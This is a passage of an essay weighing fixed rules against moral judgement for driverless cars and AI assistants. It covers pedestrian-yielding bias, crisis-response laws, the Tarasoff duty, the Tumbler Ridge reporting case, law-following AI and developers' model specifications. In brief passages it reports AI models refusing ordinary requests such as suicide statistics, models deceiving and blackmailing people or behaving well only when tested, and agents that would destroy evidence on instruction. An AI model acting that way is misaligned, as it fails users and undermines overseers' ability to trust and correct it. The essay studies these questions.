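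As Himmelreich points out, drivers give way more readily to some pedestrians than to others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. This disparity isn't a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because few drivers would say that anyone expects it of them. The norm is to give way, and some drivers break it more often when the pedestrian is Black, perhaps without noticing. A machine that learns only from what drivers do can't tell the norm from breaches of it. Learning from disapproval would help only if people regularly showed it, and people rarely honk at a driver who fails to stop at a crosswalk.

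Yoldas and colleagues tested whether language models have similar biases. They took 3,157 written descriptions of street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a detail about the pedestrian, and had each model decide whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small model, stopped in 92% of cases when the description didn't specify the pedestrian's gender, in 61% when the pedestrian was a woman, and in 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama 3.1 stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95% of the time and for every other group in the disability test at least 99.6% of the time. Most differences for GPT-4o, a much larger model, were not statistically significant.

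The models didn't necessarily learn these biases from drivers. The most consistent bias concerned disability, but the research on drivers that Yoldas and colleagues cite is about race, gender and age. Mistral, another small model, stopped slightly more often for women than for men. These models are old or small, and they were tested on text rather than on driving. Still, a company should run such a test before relying on a model's common sense.

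Customs also differ by place. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left often goes first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers hold back to let her. This "Pittsburgh left" is illegal, and an engineer from California may never have heard of it. Bindley reports that Waymo's cars now set off the moment the light changes, which would fit in well in San Francisco but could hit somebody in Pittsburgh. The custom is also risky for people crossing the side street, who have a walk signal just as the driver hurries through her turn. A company that sends cars to Pittsburgh must decide whether they should make the turn, allow others to make it, or do neither. It is probably best for the cars to let others make the turn but not make it themselves, but the company can't work that out from the custom itself.

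### The crossing game

People also change their own behaviour around driverless cars, sometimes without being asked. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The economics blog post *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019) gives illustrative payoffs for a similar game. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

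| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the game between a car and a pedestrian, going first is each player's best outcome, but the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. The game has two stable outcomes, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian crosses and the car stops. Traffic rules and social norms usually determine which happens.

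The pedestrian's best choice depends on q, the probability that the car will keep going. Crossing is worth 3(1 − q) − 5q on average, and waiting is worth q, so she should cross if q is below one third. But −5 greatly understates the harm of being run over. If the penalty is −1,000, she should cross only if q is below about 0.3%. A few drunk or distracted drivers are therefore enough to keep most people on the pavement. Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians usually give way even where they have priority.

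If everyone knows that a car always stops, q is zero. Crossing is then worth 3 and waiting is worth nothing, however bad a collision would be. Millard-Ball predicts that in a city full of such cars, pedestrians will cross wherever they like, if the cars have room to brake. A Scientific American article about his work adds that local customs will become irrelevant because every car will yield at every corner.

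Some drivers already reason this way. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes Riley Rojas, who goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo arrived before her, because she knows it will stop. The two men who trapped a passenger in San Francisco also relied on the car to stay put. But pedestrians can't always take advantage of this. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that while human drivers are still common, people may not be able to tell which cars are driverless.

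*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) seems to count against the prediction. In its near-collisions, pedestrians gave way to automated vehicles 46% of the time and to human-driven ones 37% of the time. But a computer model generated these encounters. If real pedestrians are also more cautious around automated vehicles, it may be because they don't yet know what the cars will do, and that will change with experience.

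Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take tiny steps to match its speed. A passenger could stop it at any time and had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safety switch. Three incidents at such low speed prove little, but these pedestrians were more aggressive because they knew the vehicle would stop, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

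At each step, the software of the vehicle in this experiment chose at random between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as the pedestrian got closer, but never certain to, so the pedestrian couldn't count on the vehicle yielding. A company that programmed a street car like this would be accepting a small chance of killing someone so that its passengers wouldn't have to wait, which is hard to reconcile with any duty of care. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to people might work as a deterrent without collisions. Schreiber's fright at the crosswalk gives some idea of how that would feel, though Waymo has not said that it wants to deter anyone.

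### How jaywalking became an offence

A century ago, carmakers and motoring clubs solved a similar problem by changing what pedestrians did, as the historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Before cars were common, Americans walked, traded and played in city streets, and they expected drivers to watch out for them. When cars began killing thousands of people a year, many of them children, the public mostly blamed the drivers. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 mph. Voters rejected the proposal after car dealers campaigned hard against it.

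The industry then worked to shift the blame. "Jay" was slang for an ignorant person from the countryside, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Some cities already had laws against crossing in the middle of the block, but people ignored them and police seldom enforced them. Ridicule worked better. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and in a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and the local automobile club encouraged police to embarrass offenders by blowing whistles at them. A model ordinance that the US Commerce Department backed in 1928 helped spread similar rules across the country.

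The laws became effective only after people had learned to disapprove of jaywalkers. Some of the new custom was sensible, since a driver at 40 mph can't stop for somebody who steps out just ahead. But Cincinnati's petitioners had wanted a design rule for cars, and Americans instead got a set of duties for pedestrians. The change was also reversible. Since 2023, California's police have been allowed to stop jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

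### Asking pedestrians to adapt again

Millard-Ball describes two ways planners could respond to pedestrians who no longer fear cars. They could remove crosswalks, put up fences and penalise jaywalking more strictly, or they could give busy streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the district.

Others have proposed changing people's behaviour directly. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then on the board of the driverless-car company Drive.ai, suggested that instead of building AI to handle somebody on a pogo stick, companies should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate. When Waymo's service opened in San Antonio, the city's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) told residents to be mindful of how they drive, walk and cycle around the cars. It pointed out that the cars have no driver to make eye contact with, and advised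 cyclists to ride predictably.

That is reasonable advice around any vehicle, but it becomes a problem if a manufacturer relies on it, because the people most at risk are often the least able to adapt. A child chasing a ball is unlikely to have read the city's website, and someone who is drunk or confused may not remember it. The company saves the cost of building a car that can cope with them, while people who may never have ridden in a robotaxi have to be more careful. A new custom can impose a burden similar to that of a fence along a driverless car's route, but without the budget and public decision that a fence requires.

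### Faster than statute

Defenders of custom can reply, with some justification, that it adapts faster than legislation and covers things no statute could list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that norms can change abruptly, as when smoking in public without asking permission became unacceptable quite quickly. But it also reports the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose, whereas a legislature can change a law. Norms that discriminate against women or minorities can last a long time even when they benefit hardly anyone. The campaign against jaywalking succeeded, but it took years and had the backing of a wealthy industry.

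Custom covers situations that no legislature will ever specify, such as how long to wait for an old man who has dropped his shopping in the road, or how much room to give a nervous learner. Considerate drivers know roughly what to do, and a machine that has learned from them has more guidance than the words "due care" provide. This makes custom well suited to the frequent, minor conflicts of ordinary driving. It helps much less in the case of the boy and the ball, because people learn what to expect of others by seeing them do it repeatedly, and hardly anyone has seen a driver choose between a child and the occupant of a parked car.

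Software can also change faster than people's expectations, because people around the cars learn about an update one encounter at a time. A Waymo car startled Schreiber before he worked out that the company had made its cars more aggressive. If the company had announced beforehand that its cars would start moving sooner after a pedestrian passed, he would have known what to expect, and the city could have objected.

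## AI assistants and agents that meet moral problems in ordinary use

An AI assistant is harder to constrain than a driverless car because its users choose what it has to deal with. Someone who asks for help repairing a spreadsheet may then ask whether to report the colleague who falsified it. A regulator can list the roads a car may use or the acne creams an AI may prescribe, but an assistant limited to a list of approved topics would be a different product, and many users would switch to one without such a list.

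Even an assistant built for a narrow task gets messages that raise moral problems. An airline can limit its customer-service bot to refunds and rebookings, but a stranded passenger may still write that he has missed his mother's funeral and sees no point in living.

Prevention doesn't help much either. Driving slowly prevents dilemmas because a car's speed helps to cause them, but people usually bring an assistant a problem they already have. The remaining options are reservation, advance settlement, and refusal, which is a design rule that makes the assistant decline whenever a conversation turns moral or dangerous.

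### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million of more than 800 million weekly users. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

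Ordinary personal questions are far more common. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million of the 2.6 billion messages ChatGPT then received each day. Anthropic reported in the same year that 2.9% of conversations with its Claude models were for emotional support, advice or companionship. Neither figure counts moral questions as such, and a manager's question about how to sack a friend, for example, would probably be classified as "work".

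These percentages are small, so a defender of law and custom could still call morally fraught conversations rare. But they are far more numerous than the fraught situations that cars meet. Even at the invented rate of one such situation per million miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 270 in total.

### A promise to a brother

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she has to keep a promise. Her brother swallowed a lot of paracetamol after a row with his girlfriend. He now regrets taking it, says he feels fine, and has made her swear not to tell anyone.

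The assistant could decline on the grounds that it doesn't advise on medical matters or family secrets, but refusing can also be wrong, as doing nothing can be for Scheutz's robot. People who have taken too much paracetamol often feel well for the first day while the drug damages their liver, and the antidote works best if given within about eight hours. If the refusal leads her to wait and see how he is in the morning, he could die.

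Giving her a suicide helpline number would be better than refusing, but the helpline is meant for people in despair, and she is mainly worried about her promise. She needs to know that he has to go to hospital now. An assistant could try to give her only the medical facts and leave the decision about the promise to her, but telling her that he needs treatment tonight amounts to telling her to break it.

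None of this requires machine moral judgement. A company could settle the case beforehand with a rule that hardly anyone would object to: whenever somebody may have been poisoned, the assistant tells the user to call the emergency services, whatever else the user asked.

A less urgent secret is harder to handle. Suppose the brother has stopped taking his medication for bipolar disorder, feels better than he has in years, and has asked her not to tell their parents. Whether she should tell them depends on his age, what happened the last time he stopped, and how their parents would react. A good friend would ask about those things before giving an opinion. If the assistant refuses to answer, she has no one else awake to confide in, but if it answers, it may be wrong or may talk her out of her own better judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of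 Toronto examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for this kind of influence. They found a severe potential for distorting users' value judgements in roughly one in 2,100, for instance because the user let the model decide who was in the right. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more favourably than others, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether the assistant should have answered.

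### Refusals and crisis replies in tests

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested when AI assistants refuse to answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three ever directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The models did not meaningfully distinguish among the levels in between. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer directly, and it refused some requests for basic statistics that a worried parent or a student might well need.

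In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote descriptions of patients, some of whom were thinking about suicide, and recorded when ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, displayed its crisis message. The message appeared more often when the patient had no particular method in mind than when the patient described one, even though clinicians generally regard a specific plan as a sign of greater danger.

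Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. OpenAI's own tests suggest that replies can improve quickly. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its October 2025 model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared its answers with those of the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable ones. But OpenAI wrote the standard, and the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Lawmakers who want to specify the right reply in advance would have to choose between experts when they disagree.

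OpenAI's improvements relied on more machine reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun sending conversations that show acute distress to models that reason at length before answering, because these apply its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's published sample replies also keep the conversation going. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model gently tells him that no aircraft can do that, leads him through a calming exercise, suggests a doctor and a crisis line, and then asks what frightens him most.

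### California's crisis protocol

New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must at least refer the user to a crisis service such as a hotline. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

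The companies must publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

This rule settles the matter in advance, as "stop at red" does, and it covers the clearest case well. Everyone can agree that a person who writes that he wants to die should see a hotline number. The statute leaves the rest of the reply to the company and does not specify how to recognise such a person. Companies have to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on what these are. The yearly count of referrals will also be hard to interpret, because a company could double it by showing the hotline to everybody who mentions feeling low.

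Like any general rule, the law's definition of a companion chatbot leaves some cases unclear. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. A general-purpose assistant serves all these purposes. It probably falls under the law, because people do confide in it and it isn't used "only" for work.

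SB 243 wouldn't require a referral in the case of the brother, because the woman has expressed no suicidal thoughts of her own. It also doesn't require a company to warn anyone whom a user threatens. Illinois, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals, relies on human therapists to give such warnings. Therapists in California have had such a duty for fifty years.

### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

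Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's supreme court ruled that a therapist has a duty to use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The duty applies if the therapist determines that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession. Depending on the circumstances, reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

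That is a standard rather than a rule. One of the judges, Stanley Mosk, agreed that a therapist who has actually concluded that a patient is dangerous must act. He objected to the words "should have determined", because psychiatrists predict violence so unreliably that nobody could say what a competent one would have foreseen. In 1985 the legislature brought the duty closer to a rule by limiting it to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

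Such duties may discourage people from confiding. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted similar laws, and estimated that mandatory warnings raised homicides by about 5%. He suggests that patients stop talking about violent thoughts, or that therapists avoid violent patients. Homicide rates vary for many reasons, so one study can't establish the effect, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to chatbots too.

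No statute establishes whether an AI company has a duty like a therapist's to protect people a patient threatens. The court in *Tarasoff* based that duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a company with 800 million users knows most of them far less well. But it may hold a complete written record of what a user is planning.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts 27 people wounded.

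*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, for what one lawsuit describes as "gun violence activity and planning". Employees reviewed the account and the company closed it but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral, and that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

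OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the police acknowledge in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), but it did not do so at the first opportunity. According to the website Seek Your Sounds, the province says that company representatives attended a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and asked for the RCMP's contact information the following day.

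The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police. They say the company's public relations and policy team overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denies that public relations played any part. Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, quoted by DW, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

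British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, arguing that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It could have, but the Berkeley police were called about Poddar and he still killed Tarasoff. The strength of the claim depends largely on what the shooter's account contained, which outsiders can't yet judge. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

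Software flagged the account, and as far as anyone has shown, people made the decision not to report. Advocates of reservation recommend this arrangement, but the people deciding had no law specifying when to report.

### Canada's bill

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots as well as social media. Penalties would be up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, and higher for criminal offences (DLA Piper, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026). In early December a House of Commons committee was still studying the bill, and MediaPolicy.ca expected it to change (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

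Section 51 of the Canadian bill applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. The chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction" to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available right then. DLA Piper says this requirement is almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

The rule is stricter than California's and would guarantee that people in danger hear about a human who can help. It also conflicts with OpenAI's practice of staying in the conversation. Somebody who has just confided for the first time may experience the interruption as another rejection, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the chatbot may continue the conversation afterwards. It can also be unclear whether the rule applies. Canada allows doctors to help some seriously ill people to die, so a cancer patient who asks an assistant how to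 apply may be expressing "a suicidal ideation" or may only be asking about a legal medical service. Like SB 243, section 51 doesn't cover the woman with the promise, since she intends no harm to anyone.

Requiring that a human be available also works only if there are enough humans to meet the demand. If 12 million people (an invented figure) in Canada used chatbots each week and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, helplines would have to be ready for 18,000 people a week. Waymo had a similar problem when its cars all sent requests for help during the San Francisco power cut.

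The bill is much less definite about when companies should tell the police. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. DLA Piper observes that the bill relies on companies disclosing their policies and statistics rather than on a duty to report. Law professor Michael Geist had argued for roughly that approach in March. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) treats the problem as a balance between safety and privacy. The Government of British Columbia (2026), by contrast, wants national standards with clear reporting thresholds.

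### Whether a reporting rule removes the judgement

Each available rule uses words that somebody has to interpret.

| Rule | Test for telling the police or the victim | Would it have covered the account in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy at the time | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm | OpenAI decided that it didn't |
| OpenAI's policy by February 2026 | The same risk, even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing | Yes, according to O'Leary |
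| California's law on therapists | A serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | Only if she had threatened someone identifiable |
| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Probably, but they would be advisory |

OpenAI loosened its own policy without any change in the law. It hasn't said exactly when, despite repeated questions from Global News. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March the AI minister asked the company to apply its new criteria to every message it had flagged in the past year. Some of the users who wrote them will have done nothing wrong, and the police may now visit them because OpenAI changed its policy.

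A legislature could avoid vague words by requiring companies to report every account that their software flags for violence. This would spare the reviewers a decision, but only by passing it to the engineers who set the software's threshold and the police who read the reports. OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If π is the share of users who are really planning violence, s the share of them who get reported and f the share of everyone else who gets reported, then the proportion of reports that concern a real plan is

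πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that 800 out of 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. The table shows what happens under three policies. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Reports per week | Reports about a real plan | Real plans that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flagged account | 800,720 | 720 (1 in 1,100) | 80 |
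| Lenient reviewers, who pass on 90% of the real plans and 1% of the false alarms | 8,648 | 648 (1 in 13) | 152 |
| Strict reviewers, who pass on 50% of the real plans and 0.1% of the false alarms | 1,160 | 360 (1 in 3) | 440 |

The lenient reviewers report 288 more attackers than the strict ones do, but they also send police to 7,200 more people who weren't planning anything. OpenAI has said that it avoids over-reporting partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. For a suicidal or psychotic user, it can be worse. Whoever sets a reporting rule has to choose a row, and that choice is a moral judgement about how many such visits are worth one warning about a real attack.

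That is still a good reason to have the rule. Each company now chooses its own policy in private, and has an interest in its chatbot not being known for calling the police. A legislature would have to choose in public and could attach a penalty. But a reviewer reading an ambiguous chat would still have to decide whether the grounds were reasonable.

### Obeying the law instead of sharing values

In *Prefer Law To Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that people stop worrying about machines' values altogether. He imagines somebody who has to emigrate. She would look for a country where she could earn a living, buy things cheaply and feel safe from theft and violence, and would pay little attention to how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Hanson argues that people should choose future robots the same way. As long as people and robots keep to a law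 they both accept, they can trade without caring much about each other's values.

Hanson extends this to a time when robots are far more capable than people. Humans would be like retirees in a foreign country, with no useful skills but with property to live on. They would be safe if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes its author's earlier assumption that law would protect people only while machines were about as weak as people. On a simple calculation, a much stronger machine would take people's property as soon as the gain exceeded the cost of stealing it plus whatever those people might have produced. The author later came to think that law might offer "somewhat" more protection than this suggests. One reader replied that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they could give them other values too.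 Another worried about a single machine seizing power, which law would prevent only if it also kept power divided.

More recent work applies the idea to *AI agents*, programs that act on a computer instead of just answering. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines these as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People use computers to commit crimes, so an agent that does whatever its user wants could commit them too. Suppose a company facing a lawsuit tells its agent to clear out old emails. A human employee who knew about the lawsuit might refuse to destroy evidence or talk to a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to refuse as well, and they use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that would comply. They would impose legal duties on agents without giving them the rights of legal persons.

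O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, worry most about governments' use of agents. They argue that before giving agents government power, people should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. A ruler who wants to do something illegal has always needed thousands of officials to go along, and some refuse. Replacing those officials with obedient agents would remove that check.

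*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, extends the proposal beyond obeying rules. An AI system could also use judges' methods for interpreting unclear rules, or legal ideas about what an agent owes to the person it acts for. Kolt and colleagues present this as a complement to other ways of making AI safe and ethical. Their version gives little support to the claim that machines need no moral judgement, because a system that interprets "reasonable care" as a judge would is exercising something very close to moral judgement.

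### Gaps, borders and bad laws

People mostly ask assistants about matters that the law leaves to their own conscience. In most American states, the woman with the promise would break no law by going to bed, because an ordinary person has no general duty to rescue anyone. An assistant that followed the law perfectly could let her go to bed. Hanson's emigrant doesn't ask the people around her for advice, so she can live happily among them even if they merely obey the law.

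Laws also differ among the places where an assistant is used. Suppose a woman in Texas asks an agent to order abortion pills from a doctor in New York. New York's law protects the doctor. Since December 2025, Texas has allowed private citizens to sue people who provide such pills to its residents. The agent's maker may be in California and its servers in a fourth state. An agent told to obey the law can't follow that instruction until someone decides which state's law applies, and both sides of the abortion debate would regard that decision as a moral one.

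An assistant that strictly followed local law would have to follow bad laws too. More than 60 countries still criminalise sex between people of the same sex, and an assistant there might have to turn away a gay teenager looking for support. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* doesn't argue that an AI should follow all laws, and defines the idea as compliance with "some defined set" of human rules. That avoids the worst results, but someone must pick the set, and a person who leaves out the laws against homosexuality but keeps those against fraud is using values to choose the laws.

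It is also unclear how reliably engineers can make an agent obey the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts much of the legal side of the proposal and finds a precedent in Spanish law for entities that bear duties without being legal persons, but she doubts the technical side. In experiments, capable models have deceived and blackmailed people despite instructions not to, so an agent might obey the law only while it is being tested. But this objection applies equally to machines designed to have moral values, and a breach of the law is at least easier to identify than a moral failing.

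These problems weaken the case for law as a complete substitute for values, but law is much more convincing as a minimum standard for agents that handle money, records or government power. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the modest claim in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that law-following AI is "plausibly desirable".

### How two developers mix rules and judgement

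Companies that make AI assistants now have to choose a mixture of constraints and moral judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, and Anthropic fears that a rigid rule could also damage a model's character. For example, a model might be required to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. If it had to do this even when it didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a conjecture, but narrow training can have broad effects.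 In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to endorse enslaving humans in unrelated conversations.

The constitution reserves a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for cases where an error would be catastrophic. For example, the model must never help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. A model can always obey all of these prohibitions at once by refusing, so they can't conflict the way "don't hit the boy" and "don't ram the car" did. The constitution adds that a refusal can still violate the model's other values. It also treats law as insufficient, because human conscience is a backstop when the law permits something terrible, and Anthropic wants Claude to provide that backstop too.

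OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions of late 2025, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then instructions from the businesses that build on its models, then those of users, and finally defaults that anyone can change. The fixed rules include obeying applicable law and not encouraging self-harm. OpenAI keeps them few because it expects AI to become something like basic infrastructure, which it thinks shouldn't impose one company's views on everybody. Within the rules, the model must still interpret what people mean. In the October 2025 revision, OpenAI told it to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, which take judgement to recognise whatever the rank of the instruction.

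| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A few prohibitions against catastrophic harm | A top tier that includes obeying the law |
| Everything else | The model weighs considerations, within a general order of priorities | The model follows the highest-ranking instruction that applies, then defaults |
| Main worry | A rigid rule gives a bad result or teaches a bad lesson | The model pursues aims that nobody gave it |

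The two documents differ partly in emphasis, since each contains much of what the other emphasises. A model following either would probably advise getting the brother to hospital. The models might differ over the secret about his medication, where Anthropic's has more freedom to give its opinion and OpenAI's is more likely to help the woman reach her own view. Tests of models' moral reasoning give some support to Anthropic's confidence in judgement, but they have mostly used written dilemmas rather than conversations with a frightened person who may be leaving something out.

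OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly the same rule on reporting users to the authorities. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. Anthropic's constitution accepts that a model could in principle be right to report serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, but tells Claude to rule this out for now, because its judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no procedures for handling such reports. Anthropic says it may revisit this. Under the current rules, a model that learns of a planned shooting can refuse to help and try to talk the user out of it, but only people at the company can call the police.
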